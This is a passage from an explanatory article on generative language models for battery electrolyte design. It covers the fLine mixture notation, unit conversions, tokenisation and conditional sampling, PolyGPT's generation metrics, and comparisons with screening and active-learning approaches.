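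In this made-up format, vertical bars separate the parts. The line lists LiFSI at 1.5 moles per litre, then DME and a fluorinated ether called TTE in a molar ratio of 1 to 2.5, then the temperature in kelvin. The spaces and bars matter because SMILES already uses digits and dots. Without a space, software would read the 1 after `COCCOC` as the start of a ring.

A model that only predicts properties doesn't need the whole mixture in one line of text. The researcher already knows the recipe and can enter the salt, concentration and temperature separately, as Amanchukwu's laboratory did with its earlier models. IBM's conductivity predictor, described in *Chemical Foundation Model Guided Design of High Ionic Conductivity Electrolyte Formulations* (2025), reads the formulation from a customised string but takes the temperature as a separate input. A generator has to produce the amounts itself,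 so its output must include them.

The line includes temperature as well as the ingredients because a conductivity of 10 mS/cm means little without it. Warm liquids flow more easily and usually conduct better. If the model generates the temperature too, it could meet a conductivity target by pairing a mediocre mixture with 60 °C, so a researcher who wants a room-temperature electrolyte should fix that value or check it.

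It is unclear whether fLine has a separate field for additives. Amanchukwu describes complete formulations with "multiple different salts, multiple different solvents" and doesn't mention additives separately. A notation could treat an additive as another solvent with a very small share, if it recorded shares precisely enough. If shares came in steps of 5%, 2% vinylene carbonate would round to zero, even though that amount can determine how well the surface film forms.

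The team says fLine could also include current density and capacity, which would help with Coulombic efficiency (CE), but these would not be enough. Pan, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Metal Battery Anode*, list published CE values for lithium on copper, including two for 1.2 moles of LiFSI per litre of a fluorinated ether called F5DEE. Both tests used the same current density and capacity, but the long cycling test gave 99.90%, averaged over cycles 100 to 600, and a quick ten-cycle test gave 99.5%. Those figures imply a fivefold difference in lithium loss per cycle. For another fluorinated ether, the quick test gave the higher value, 99.52% against 99.3%, so no simple correction converts one result into the other. A line paired with a CE value should also record the test method and the cycles averaged.

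### One recipe in two forms

Pan and colleagues write one well-known electrolyte both as "1LiFSI-1.2DME-3TTE" and as "1.5 M LiFSI in DME/TTE". The first form gives the ratio of the components in moles. In the second, M means moles of salt per litre of finished solution. Converting the first into the second requires the molar mass of each component and the density of the mixture.

| Component | Moles | Grams per mole | Grams | Share by moles | Share by mass |
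|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiFSI | 1 | 187.1 | 187.1 | 19.2% | 18.9% |
| DME | 1.2 | 90.1 | 108.1 | 23.1% | 10.9% |
| TTE | 3 | 232.1 | 696.2 | 57.7% | 70.2% |

The whole batch weighs 991.4 grams and contains one mole of salt. If its density is about 1.49 grams per millilitre, it fills 0.667 litres, and the concentration is 1/0.667, or 1.5 moles per litre.

Someone without the solution's density might add up the volumes of the pure solvents instead. DME weighs roughly 0.87 grams per millilitre and TTE about 1.53, so together they take up about 580 millilitres. That gives 1.7 moles per litre, which is 15% too high because the dissolved salt also takes up room. Chemists who divide the moles of salt by the mass of the solvent alone get a third number, 1.24 moles per kilogram. No fixed factor converts this to moles per litre. Here the dense TTE makes the per-kilogram figure lower than the per-litre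 one, but in a concentrated solution in DME alone, the per-kilogram figure is higher.

The reverse calculation is harder because it also requires the ratio between the solvents. From 1.5 moles of LiFSI per litre and the density, a chemist can calculate that a litre holds 1,206 grams of solvent, but not how much of that is DME. The label "1.5 M LiFSI in DME/TTE" could therefore describe many different recipes. If the chemist also knows that the molar ratio of DME to TTE is 1:2.5, the litre must contain 1.8 moles of DME and 4.5 of TTE, which gives the original ratio of 1:1.2:3 for LiFSI, DME and TTE.

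The missing ratio matters because TTE is a diluent that barely binds lithium, which leaves only 1.2 DME molecules per lithium ion. Without the TTE, the same salt and DME would make a solution of 4 to 5 moles per litre. A model given only "1.5 M" would treat this electrolyte as an ordinary dilute one, although it behaves like a concentrated one around the lithium ions.

Mixing up units causes a similar problem. If a program reads the ratio of 1 to 2.5 as being by volume, the recipe becomes roughly 1:1.6:2.7 by moles at the same salt concentration, with a third more DME for each lithium ion. The training data would then pair the measured CE of 99.3% with a liquid nobody tested. Both versions look plausible, so a simple check for implausible values wouldn't catch the mistake.

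The list that Pan and colleagues compiled has many such problems. It gives some recipes in moles per litre, one in moles per kilogram, and others as mole ratios. One recipe is written "2.5 M LiFSI, 0.2 m LiPF6". By convention, a lower-case m means moles per kilogram of solvent, so either this recipe mixes two units or one letter has the wrong case. The list gives no ratio for several mixed solvents, including a blend of an ether and toluene that had the highest CE in the ten-cycle tests, 99.70%.

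For *CheMixHub*, a collection of about 500,000 data points on mixtures, Rajaonson, Rajabi Kochi and colleagues (2025) converted every composition to mole fractions and discarded entries that lacked the information needed for the conversion. Where a source gave no temperature, they assumed 25 °C and flagged the value so that a model can learn to give it less weight. The mole-fraction rule would remove the toluene blend from the list of CE values unless someone got the ratio from the original paper.

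Mole fractions also have the advantage over moles per litre that they don't change with temperature. Organic liquids typically expand by about 0.1% per degree, so a solution with 1.5 moles per litre at 25 °C has about 1.45 at 60 °C. Chemists usually report the concentration at which they prepared the liquid, even when they measured its conductivity at a higher temperature. A notation that uses moles per litre needs a rule for which of the two concentrations to write.

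### Order, digits and sums

The components of a mixture have no inherent order, but a line of text has to list them in one. Two salts and four solvents can be listed in 720 orders, or 48 if the salts always come first. A model that treats each order as a different recipe wastes much of its training and may predict different properties for the same liquid.

The university's announcement doesn't describe fLine's rules for ordering molecules or handling numbers, but the simplest common remedy for varying order is to sort the molecules. If they are sorted by amount, changing a blend from 49% to 51% of one solvent swaps the two molecules in the line and makes a tiny change look large. Sorting alphabetically by SMILES avoids that. The alternative is to show the model each recipe in several orders with the same property values, so that it learns to ignore the order. This uses more computing and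 adds no new measurements. Even with shuffled training data, researchers have to sort the generated recipes before counting how many are new, because otherwise a known recipe in a different order would count as new.

Sorting doesn't remove every duplicate. Equal moles of LiFSI and NaPF6 dissolve into the same four ions as equal moles of LiPF6 and NaFSI, so two different lines would describe the same liquid. A notation could list ions instead of salts, but the model would then have to make the positive and negative charges balance.

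Numbers cause trouble because a language model handles them as text. It may split 1.2 into three symbols, "1", "." and "2", and it starts training without any information that 2 is closer to 3 than to 9. The usual training penalty depends only on the probability the model gave to the correct next symbol. Suppose the correct concentration is 1.2 moles per litre and two models have each written "1." so far. The first gives "2" a probability of 20% and "3" a probability of 80%, while the second gives 20% to "2" and 80% to "9". Both receive the same penalty, although the first is off by 0.08 moles per litre on average and the second by 0.56.

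With enough examples, a model learns roughly how numbers relate, but electrolyte data are scarce, so it helps to make the task easier. Writing every number with the same number of decimals prevents 1.5 and 1.50 from counting as different text. Some designers divide the range into steps and give each step a single symbol, which shortens the line but limits precision. With steps of 0.25, for example, the DME share of 1.2 in the recipe above becomes 1.25. Others have the model write a placeholder for each number, and a separate part of the network supplies a continuous value. Training can then penalise a large error more than a small one.

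Ratios written as fractions must also add up to one. If a model gives the shares of three solvents as 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, they total 1.1. Dividing each by 1.1 corrects the total but changes the model's shares to about 0.27, 0.45 and 0.27. The notation can instead leave out the last share and let software calculate it, although this fails if the others already add up to more than one. Ratios such as 1:1.2:3 don't need a fixed total, but the same recipe can also be written as 2:2.4:6. Fixing one component at 1 removes this ambiguity.

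None of these repairs checks the chemistry. A line for EMP with one mole of LiFSA per litre would be well formed, even though that mixture separates into two layers.

### Models that treat a mixture as a set

A model can also avoid the ordering problem by taking the mixture as an unordered set. The simplest design turns each molecule into a list of numbers h, multiplies it by the molecule's share w, and adds up the results:

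y = g(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ)

Here g is a neural network that turns the total into a prediction y. Swapping two components leaves the total unchanged, so their order cannot affect the prediction. The formula also works for any number of components, and it gives the same answer whether someone lists DME once at 20% or twice at 10% each. The weakness is that each molecule's h is the same regardless of the other components, so the network has to infer from the total alone that DME binds lithium and TTE barely does.

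Li, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Mixture Models for Electrolyte Conductivity Prediction*, built GeoMix, a set model that represents such interactions atom by atom. GeoMix represents each molecule as a group of atoms with positions in space and attaches the molecule's share of the mixture to each atom. One network processes the solvents and another processes the salts, and both pass information between the atoms inside each molecule.

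GeoMix then passes information between molecules. Each molecule has its own coordinates, and rotating them doesn't change the liquid, so the model finds a set of axes for each molecule based on the directions in which its atoms spread out most. It uses these axes to convert between one molecule's coordinates and another's. Finally, it averages over the atoms and the molecules, adds conditions such as temperature, and predicts conductivity. Reordering the molecules, renumbering the atoms or rotating any molecule doesn't change the prediction. GeoMix's design guarantees this consistency, which a text model can only learn approximately.

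GeoMix consistently predicted electrolyte conductivity better than the models Li and colleagues compared it with on two public datasets, CALiSol and DiffMix. Those models included ordinary neural networks and graph networks with and without spatial information. The result is good evidence that modelling interactions between atoms in different molecules helps. It is weaker evidence that treating a mixture as a set works better than writing it as text, because the models named in the abstract do not include a transformer that reads a whole recipe as one line. Li and colleagues' criticism of SMILES-based methods is aimed at models that encode each molecule separately and add up the results. A transformer that reads the full line can relate the lithium ion directly to an oxygen in DME, although it has no coordinates.

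Another weakness of GeoMix is that its final average gives every component equal weight, so an additive at 0.1% counts as much as the main solvent. The network has to learn from the shares attached to the atoms how much to discount the additive. The simple formula gives the same answer whether DME appears once at 20% or twice at 10%, but GeoMix's design doesn't guarantee this.

The larger difference is that GeoMix predicts the conductivity of a known mixture but doesn't propose new ones. Text suits generation because the model can spell out a molecule nobody has made, then add another component or stop. Order-independent models can also generate mixtures, however. *A Unified Predictive and Generative Solution for Liquid Electrolyte Formulation* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a ByteDance model that does so. The two approaches are also easy to combine, since software can turn each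 generated line into a set and pass it to a model like GeoMix for a separate conductivity prediction.

### Mixtures outside batteries

Amanchukwu says fLine is "useful for mixtures in general", and Kim and colleagues begin their abstract with the importance of mixtures in materials science, pharmaceuticals and chemistry, but the evidence they describe comes from electrolytes. Work on other liquids gives the broader claim some support. In *Predicting the formation of NADES using a transformer-based model*, Ayres, Gomez and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on SMILES strings and then tuned it to predict which combinations form natural deep eutectic solvents, mixtures that could replace traditional organic solvents in drugs, food and farming. Predicting whether a mixture will form is easier than writing a new recipe with exact amounts.

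Text is most useful when the number of components varies. *Dataset of solubility values for organic compounds in binary mixtures of solvents* fits in a simpler table because each of its roughly 175,000 entries covers one dissolved compound in at most two solvents. The table has columns for structure, temperature and amounts, with the units in the headings. Such a table would be clumsy for electrolytes, where one recipe has two components and the next has seven.

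Very complex mixtures would be hard to write in a line notation. The fuels in CheMixHub contain up to 121 components and the scents up to 43. The largest fuel might take a couple of thousand characters, and the model would have to keep 121 shares consistent. Polymers would also be difficult, because a sample contains chains of many lengths. Rajaonson and colleagues write only the repeating unit in SMILES and record the average molar mass separately. A notation like fLine would need an extra field for that mass. The ElectrolyteGPT team says that fLine can accept new variables and work with chemical languages other than SMILES, so adding the field looks feasible.

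The claim is weakest for products whose properties depend on how they are made. An electrolyte is a solution, so two chemists who dissolve the same pure ingredients in the same amounts should get the same liquid, whichever they add first. The properties of paint, mayonnaise and concrete also depend on factors such as droplet or particle size, stirring speed and setting time, which a list of molecules, amounts and a temperature doesn't include.

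## Training the model and asking it for candidates

Training adjusts a transformer until it is good at predicting the next symbol in each line of its electrolyte data. To generate a new line, software repeats this prediction, adding one symbol at a time.

### Learning to predict the next token

Software first splits each line into tokens, the units a language model reads and writes. *Llamol* (Dobberstein, Maass and Hamaekers, 2024) describes a generator of organic molecules for flow batteries, which store energy in tanks of liquid. The generator's software splits SMILES into single characters but keeps anything in square brackets whole, so `[Li+]` would be one token.

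The solvent DME, `COCCOC`, becomes six tokens plus an end-of-line marker, which gives the model seven predictions to learn from. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training uses the probability of the correct token. The values below are made up.

| Text so far | Correct next token | Probability the model gave it |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `C` | 0.7 |
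| `C` | `O` | 0.2 |
| `CO` | `C` | 0.9 |
| `COC` | `C` | 0.5 |
| `COCC` | `O` | 0.3 |
| `COCCO` | `C` | 0.9 |
| `COCCOC` | end of line | 0.4 |

Ending the line after `CO` or `COCCO` would give an alcohol, which reacts with lithium metal. A model trained on electrolyte solvents should learn that these lines nearly always continue, which is why the two values are 0.9.

The training loss is the average of −ln(probability) over the positions, here 0.71. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum, 0.5 adds 0.69 and 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the loss most. After each batch of examples, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) would affect the loss, then adjusts them all slightly to lower the loss.

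*PolyGPT* (Akash and Das, 2026) reports a loss of 0.207 for a polymer generator, measured on polymers held back from training. This means the model typically assigned the correct token a probability of about 81%. Those polymers averaged 84 tokens, and at 81% per token, the probability of predicting all 84 correctly is roughly one in 40 million. A model can therefore predict single tokens very well and still generate an enormous variety of molecules.

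Inside a transformer, each token becomes a list of numbers, which a stack of layers updates. Llamol has eight layers and PolyGPT twelve. In each layer, a step called attention brings in information from elsewhere in the line. The model calculates a query q for the current position, and a key k and a value v for every position up to and including it. Position j then gets a weight proportional to

e^(q·kⱼ/√d)

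where d is the length of the query. The current position receives the average of the values under these weights. During training the whole line is already in memory, so a mask sets the weights of later tokens to zero. Without the mask, the model could simply copy the next token.

Attention is useful for mixtures because the right amount of one component depends on the others. LiFSA and the ether EMP, for example, form a uniform liquid only at some concentrations. When a model generates the concentration digit, attention lets the salt and solvent tokens influence which digit it picks.

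### Supplying the targets

In conditional generation, the probabilities also depend on the requested properties:

p(x | c) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, c)

Here x is the whole line and xₜ is its token at position t. The tokens x₁ to xₜ₋₁ are the text so far, and c is the set of targets, for example a conductivity of 10 mS/cm and a viscosity of 3 mPa·s. The symbol ∏ denotes the product of the probabilities for all positions, including the end marker. The first token has no text before it, so its probability depends only on c.

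During training, c holds the known properties of each example. If lines with a high conductivity often contain a certain solvent, the model can lower its loss by making that solvent more probable whenever c contains a high conductivity. To generate candidates, the researcher sets c to the desired values.

This kind of training never tests whether a generated liquid has the requested property. Akash and Das, for instance, included no term for property errors in their loss. Much of a SMILES string is predictable from its grammar and from chemists' usual habits, so a model can reach a fairly low loss while making little use of c.

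Researchers also need a way to leave properties out. A published electrolyte may have a measured conductivity but no viscosity, and a user may care about only one of them. Dobberstein and colleagues turn each target into a list of numbers with a learned label for the property, then put these lists before the molecule. In each training batch, they delete each condition with a probability of 15%. With three numerical properties and one optional molecular fragment, about half the batches keep all four conditions and about one in 2,000 keeps none. This lets the same model work with any combination of conditions.

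Akash and Das combine the targets into a single condition vector. PolyGPT accepts nine numerical properties, and each has two inputs, a value and a marker that is 1 if the user specified the property and 0 if not. To put the properties on a common scale, they subtract each property's average in the training data and divide by its standard deviation. The glass-transition temperature (Tg), above which a glassy polymer becomes rubbery, averages 498.8 K in the main dataset. A request for 498.8 K therefore becomes 0, which is also the value for an unspecified Tg, and the marker distinguishes the two. The network then converts all eighteen inputs into one list of numbers that influences every token.

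Akash and Das varied how many properties each training example specified. One property was labeled in only 67 of 6,183 electrolyte polymer records, and the markers let Akash and Das keep the other 6,116 in the training data without inventing values. Electrolyte records have similar gaps, with far fewer measurements of CE than of conductivity.

### Sampling and temperature

A trained model gives each possible next token a score. Software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random, adds it to the line and runs the model again, until it draws the end marker. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how far the draw favours high scores. It has nothing to do with the temperature of the electrolyte. For a score s and a sampling temperature τ, a token's probability is proportional to e^(s/τ). With three possible tokens that score 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are:

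| Score | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| 1 | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| 0 | 2% | 9% | 19% |

At a low temperature, the model picks the most probable tokens more often, so it makes fewer errors but repeats itself more. Suppose a line has twenty positions with these same three scores. At τ = 1, the model picks the top token at every position in about one line out of 3,500. At τ = 0.5, it does so in about one line out of 17, and all of those lines are the same molecule. A high temperature gives more variety but also more broken structures and missed targets.

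### ElectrolyteGPT's two jobs

The team trained ElectrolyteGPT to generate only materials that met its property standards, according to UChicago News. Neither the announcement nor Kim and colleagues' abstract gives a parameter count or explains how those standards enter the network. Amanchukwu says the team worked with "limited data as well as the limited parameters that we run". "Limited parameters" probably refers to the size of the model, because he adds that the team would like to make such models "bigger and better".

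The model has two jobs. The first is to invent solvents. It outputs a single molecule, which must be one that chemists can make and that would work in a battery. Zhang and colleagues' system also designs solvents. The second job is to compose a formulation, where the molecules may all be familiar and the difficulty is choosing which ones to combine and in what amounts. ByteDance's model, which Yang and colleagues describe, also proposes whole mixtures.

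The same target can mean different things for a formulation and a solvent. A chemist can measure a formulation's conductivity directly, but a pure solvent hardly conducts, so a conductivity target for a solvent makes sense only for a specified salt, concentration and temperature. The same is true of CE, since a solvent that reaches 99% with one salt may do much worse with another.

In principle, the model can include an invented solvent in a mixture, because it spells out each molecule in fLine instead of picking it from a fixed list. Kim and colleagues write that they synthesised generated solvents and prepared the formulations, but it is unclear from the abstract whether the model ever put a new solvent into a mixture itself. Chemists may instead have taken a generated solvent and chosen the salt and concentration themselves, which would test the solvent but provide little evidence of the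 model's ability to compose a recipe around it.

Jaemin Kim, the paper's first author, told UChicago News that ElectrolyteGPT can generate novel candidates that have all the desired properties at once. This could be true even if the model rarely succeeds. Neither the announcement nor the abstract gives a success rate, or the share of outputs that were valid, unique or new.

### Valid, unique and new

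Akash and Das published such rates for PolyGPT, a model with 38.3 million parameters that they trained on a consumer graphics card. It generates polymers for solid electrolytes, in which ions move through a polymer instead of a liquid. Polymers with a low Tg are of interest because their flexible chains help ions move. PolyGPT generates only a polymer's repeating unit. It does not choose a salt or any amounts, and it has no conductivity target, so its task is closer to inventing a solvent than to composing a formulation.

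The training data combined about 102.5 million hypothetical polymers with a much smaller collection of 5,935 groups of equivalent polymers linked to lithium electrolytes. Users can add an electrolyte marker to request polymers like those in the smaller collection. Akash and Das generated 30,000 outputs for each of four requests. In the table, "low Tg" means a target glass transition temperature of 246 K (−27 °C).

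| Request | Valid | Unique among valid outputs | New and distinct, as a share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.99% | 44.0% |
| Electrolyte marker | 99.6% | 51.7% | 29.2% |
| Low Tg | 99.2% | 96.0% | 68.7% |
| Low Tg and electrolyte marker | 99.5% | 39.1% | 23.2% |

An output is valid if it follows the rules of the notation and of chemical bonding. `C1COC(=O)O` fails because the ring that starts at the 1 never closes, and `C(C)(C)(C)(C)C` fails because its first carbon has five bonds. Software catches both errors immediately, but it would accept `COOOOC`, even though a chain of four oxygens falls apart easily. A model with 99.5% validity has therefore learned these rules, but its molecules may still be impossible to make or unsuitable for a battery. For a formulation, software should also check that the amounts make sense and the charges balance.

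Uniqueness measures how often outputs repeat. With the electrolyte marker on, nearly half of PolyGPT's valid outputs duplicated others, because the marker restricts generation to a small region of chemistry where the model runs out of distinct outputs. Repetition increases with the number of attempts. For the combined request, uniqueness averaged 58% within each batch of 10,000 but was only 39% when Akash and Das pooled three batches. Uniqueness percentages from runs of very different sizes therefore can't be compared.

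An output is new if it is absent from the training data. Repeating a training example is the easiest way for a generator to produce something plausible, but it usually has no value for discovery. It can still be useful as a test, and Zhang and colleagues checked whether their system could rediscover known fluorinated and phosphorus-containing compounds, which would be evidence that it can find good solvents. A molecule absent from the training data may already be known to chemists, so researchers also have to search the large chemical databases to support Kim's claim that generative AI can produce a molecule nobody has synthesised.

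Novelty is easier to achieve with mixtures than with single molecules, and it means less. Changing a ratio from 1.2 to 1.3 gives a recipe that isn't in the data, although the liquid may be almost identical. If three amounts can each take ten values, one familiar set of ingredients gives a thousand formally different recipes. A useful count would list new molecules, new combinations of known molecules, and new amounts separately.

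Training for longer does not necessarily help a model propose new polymers. Akash and Das chose the version of PolyGPT with the lowest loss on validation data, which came after 43,000 updates of its parameters. To compare saved versions, they requested a low Tg with the electrolyte marker and counted the distinct, new polymers whose predicted Tg fell within 50 K of the target. These made up 53.6% of attempts after 10,000 updates but only 28.3% after 43,000. The earlier version's average Tg error was just 2 K larger, so it was clearly better at this request for a laboratory looking for new materials, despite its higher loss.

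Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.2 had a similar effect. For the same request, the share of distinct, new polymers close to the target rose from 27.5% to 35.0%, while the average error grew from 25.9 to 28.8 K. When Akash and Das made no request, the higher temperature cut validity from 99.3% to 98.0%. Restricting the model to the 20 or 50 most probable tokens made almost no difference.

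### One target and several at once

Akash and Das tested eight of the nine numerical properties one at a time, with the electrolyte marker off. When they raised the requested Tg from 437 to 561 K, a difference of 123.5 K, the average predicted Tg rose by 116.2 K. Individual polymers were further off, with average errors of 41.5 K at the lower target and 31.3 K at the higher one. The electronic band gap of the bulk polymer rose by only 57% of the requested amount.

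Next, the team copied two or five property values from single training records and requested them together, so each set of targets was already assigned to an example in the data. In the two-property tests, 49–58% of outputs met both targets within the allowed margins. With five properties, only 8–16% met all of them. The success rate inevitably falls as targets are added. A model that hit each target 75% of the time, independently of the others, would hit two together 56% of the time and all five 24% of the time. PolyGPT did worse than this with five properties, and one of the added properties, the tendency to crystallise, was particularly hard to hit.

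A success rate of 10% isn't a serious problem in itself, because generating candidates takes little compute. A researcher who needs a hundred successful candidates can generate a thousand or more and discard the failures, provided that the models that predict the properties are accurate enough to identify the successes.

The average error can also be misleading. For the low Tg target, adding the electrolyte marker reduced the error slightly, from 27.0 to 26.1 K, but the share of attempts that gave distinct polymers within 50 K of the target fell from 82.4% to 32.3%. Counting only polymers absent from the training data, the share fell from 59.9% to 19.7%, or from 17,970 candidates to 5,912, each out of 30,000 attempts.

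### When the scorer also supplied the labels

Akash and Das obtained all of these Tg values from property predictors, not laboratory measurements. The same predictors had filled in missing labels for the electrolyte polymers in the training data, so PolyGPT learned partly to produce structures that they associate with a low Tg. The scores can show that it learned to do this, but they don't reveal the predictors' errors, which affect the labels and the scores alike. Akash and Das say that their results measure agreement with the predictors and do not verify the properties.

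On polymers with known values that it had not trained on, the Tg predictor was off by 21.7 K on average. It estimated that generated polymers missed the low Tg target by 27.0 K on average. If it is as accurate on generated polymers as on known ones, the true average miss could be anywhere from about 5 to 49 K, depending on whether the errors tend to cancel or add up. The predictor is probably less accurate on new structures, as Amanchukwu's earlier electrolyte models were, according to the University of Chicago. For crystallisation tendency, the PolyGPT predictor's average error was 12.7 percentage points, more than the 10-point margin that counted as a hit.

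The way a structure is written can change its predicted Tg. Akash and Das found two descriptions of what appears to be the same polymer, for which the predictor gave Tg values of 326 K and 349 K. A generator could therefore seem to improve just by switching from one description to the other.

Selecting the candidates with the highest predicted CE adds another bias. Suppose a model generates 1,000 electrolytes, all with a true CE of 98.5%, and a predictor scores them with random errors whose standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points. The highest predicted CE will be about 99.5%. By the formula for anode-free cells, a CE of 99.5% gives 44 cycles before capacity falls below 80%, while the true CE of 98.5% gives only 14. The more candidates a team generates, the more random errors inflate the scores at the top of its list.

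Dobberstein and colleagues avoided most of these problems by choosing simple properties for Llamol, such as molecular weight, which software calculates from the structure. They could check every output with the same formula that produced the training labels. No such formula exists for conductivity or CE. Researchers can instead train a second predictor on separate measurements, so that it at least makes different mistakes, or use physical calculations. Deerattrakul and colleagues check generated solvents with quantum-mechanical calculations and molecular dynamics, whose errors don't come from the generator's training labels.

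### Requests outside the data

A conditional generator has no built-in check on its target. It accepts any number, including one far outside its training data, and usually produces a valid output.

With PolyGPT, for example, Akash and Das again raised the requested Tg from 437 to 561 K, this time with the electrolyte marker on. The average predicted value rose by only 29.8 K, about a quarter of the requested change, compared with 94% when the marker was off. At 561 K the average error was 159 K, five times as large as without the marker. The reason may be that the training data included many polymers with a high Tg and many electrolyte polymers, but hardly any that were both. Of 5,808 groups of electrolyte polymers, 1,728 had a Tg label within 25 K of 437 K, but none had a label within 50 K of 561 K.

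Requests for particular chemical features failed in the same way. PolyGPT included polyphosphazene, a chain of alternating phosphorus and nitrogen atoms, in 99.7% of attempts with the electrolyte marker off and in none with it on. Only one electrolyte group in the training data contained polyphosphazene. Requests for polycarbonate, which appeared in 3,485 groups, still succeeded in 96% of attempts. Akash and Das caution that these counts do not prove that sparse data caused the failures, though it is the obvious explanation.

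When a target has little effect on the output, the problem is easy to miss in a single batch because the molecules look reasonable and the software reports no error. Researchers can check for this by raising the target in steps and seeing whether the predicted property rises too. Where the predicted property levels off, the target no longer has much effect. This check is particularly important for CE because the most desirable values are at the very edge of the data. A generator could still produce a plausible electrolyte for a CE target of 101%, which is physically impossible over repeated cycles.

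## Other ways to find a formulation and when each is preferable

Instead of training a conditional generator like ElectrolyteGPT, a laboratory that wants a new electrolyte can score a long list of recipes with a property model, use a model to choose experiments in small batches, generate solvents without the rest of the mixture, or have a language-model agent search the literature for ideas. These methods need different data and lead to different candidates.

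| Method | What it needs | What it can propose |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | A property model and a list of recipes | The best recipes on the list |
| Active learning | A few dozen measurements and the means to keep testing | Candidates from a list, a few at a time |
| Mixture generator | Thousands of labelled mixtures, measured or simulated | Whole recipes, in some designs with new molecules |
| Solvent generator | A large set of plausible molecules and several property models | New molecules, without salts or amounts |
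| Language-model agent | A relevant literature and experts to test the ideas | Substances that someone has already described |

### Screening recipes made from known components

*Chemical Foundation Model Guided Design of High Ionic Conductivity Electrolyte Formulations* describes the most direct approach. IBM's researchers took SMI-TED, a transformer with 289 million parameters that had learned the patterns of SMILES from 91 million molecules, and tuned it on 13,666 published conductivity values for lithium electrolytes. These electrolytes covered 51 solvents and 15 salts, and 77% of them contained carbonates.

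On a random tenth of the data, predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.28, so a predicted 10 mS/cm means roughly 8 to 13. The error is probably larger for entirely new recipes, because this was a random split. Pretraining on 91 million molecules seems to have helped SMI-TED with rare ingredients. A graph network first trained on only 500 battery molecules made large errors on fluorinated ethers and on lithium nitrate, a salt with a single training example, but the tuned SMI-TED did not.

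A program then assembled 100,000 random recipes from components in the dataset that the laboratory could obtain. Each had one salt, making up 5 to 15% of the molecules, and up to five solvents. The model predicted that 3,351 of them would exceed 10 mS/cm at 20 °C, roughly the conductivity of a standard LiPF6 electrolyte. The team chose 16 of these with high predicted conductivity, covering several salts, and mixed them. Seven exceeded 10 mS/cm.

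That is a success rate of 44%, but with only 16 tests the true rate could plausibly be from about 23% to 67%. The researchers compare it with rates of about 10% in studies that generate other materials, most of which check their results by calculation. Random recipes from the same list would have been a better comparison, because they would show how much the model improved the success rate.

The best-known results are conductivity gains of 82% for an electrolyte with LiFSI and 172% for one with lithium difluoro(oxalato)borate (LiDFOB), each relative to the most conductive electrolyte with the same salt in IBM's own dataset. The LiFSI recipe combines dimethyl carbonate, methyl formate, propionitrile and 2-methyltetrahydrofuran, and it reached 19.14 mS/cm. An 82% gain implies a baseline of about 10.5 mS/cm. The model had predicted 10.52 mS/cm for the new recipe, so it correctly identified a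 good conductor but did not predict any improvement over the baseline.

The LiDFOB baseline is much weaker because the dataset held only two electrolytes with that salt, both with DME as the sole solvent. The new recipe uses γ-butyrolactone, diglyme and 2-methyltetrahydrofuran. The IBM team acknowledges that other chemists had recently begun studying LiDFOB in γ-butyrolactone because the pair conducts well. The model had no examples of that pair, so the result is good evidence that it can extrapolate, but doesn't show that the recipe beats every known electrolyte. With LiPF6, which chemists have spent thirty years optimising, the best new recipe only matched the best in the dataset.

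The researchers selected for conductivity alone, so these liquids may break down in a cell. Propionitrile, for instance, is a nitrile, a class that Amanchukwu's laboratory excludes from its own searches as unsuitable.

Random screening also depends on good recipes being common. IBM's model passed about one recipe in 30. If one recipe in 30 met each of four targets independently, only about one in 800,000 would meet all four. A list of 100,000 would probably contain none.

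### Active learning with 58 results

IBM's model trained on its data once and then ranked the whole list. In active learning, a model instead picks a few experiments, retrains on the results and picks again. Amanchukwu's laboratory used this approach in *Active learning accelerates electrolyte solvent screening for anode-free lithium metal batteries* (Ma, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), before the work on ElectrolyteGPT appeared.

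They started with 58 cycling results from the laboratory's own anode-free cells. The target was a cell's capacity in its 20th cycle as a fraction of the cathode's theoretical capacity, which reflects both the large loss in the first cycle and the slower fade afterwards. Among the 45 cells with lithium iron phosphate cathodes, 20th-cycle capacity ranged from 0.03 to 122.5 milliampere-hours per gram (mAh/g), compared with a theoretical capacity of about 170 mAh/g. The set included many failures, which are mostly missing from published data.

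The search covered about 380,000 solvents from eMolecules and PubChem. The team had removed molecules with unsuitable chemical groups and used the laboratory's earlier conductivity model to exclude electrolytes with a predicted value below 0.8 mS/cm.

The model was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives each prediction its own uncertainty. It took in the structures of the solvent and salt, the salt concentration, the amount of electrolyte and the cathode's capacity. Ma and colleagues trained four versions, which make different assumptions about how smoothly performance varies between similar electrolytes, and averaged them. They then ranked solvents by expected improvement, the average amount by which a solvent should beat the best result so far if failures count as zero:

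EI = (μ − f*) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − f*)/σ

Here μ is the predicted result, σ its uncertainty and f* the best result so far. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. If the best cell so far kept 0.70 of its theoretical capacity, a solvent with a prediction of 0.72 ± 0.02 has an expected improvement of 0.022. One with a prediction of 0.60 ± 0.20 ranks higher, at 0.040, because it has a fair chance of being much better. As results come in and uncertainties shrink, the ranking shifts towards solvents with high predictions.

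The campaign followed this pattern. The solvents in the first batch had an average similarity of 0.12 to their closest match in the starting data, on a scale where 1 means identical fingerprints. In later batches the average rose to about 0.5 to 0.6, and most of the solvents were ethers.

People also helped choose each batch of about ten. For the first six batches, they favoured solvents that cost less than $1,000 per gram and would arrive within two weeks. This usually meant choosing from the top 5,000 in the ranking, and sometimes from the top 10,000. When several suggested molecules were nearly identical, they tested half. After the fifth batch, they dropped chlorinated solvents, all of which had performed badly.

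According to the paper's published *Peer Review File*, 14 of the 65 solvents tested failed to dissolve one mole of LiFSA (the salt IBM's team calls LiFSI) per litre. Seven of the 65 made high-performing electrolytes. Judging by their labels, one came from the fifth batch, one from the sixth and five from the seventh. The model had more data by then, but the team had also begun to synthesise promising molecules that nobody sold, so better predictions may account for only part of the late success.

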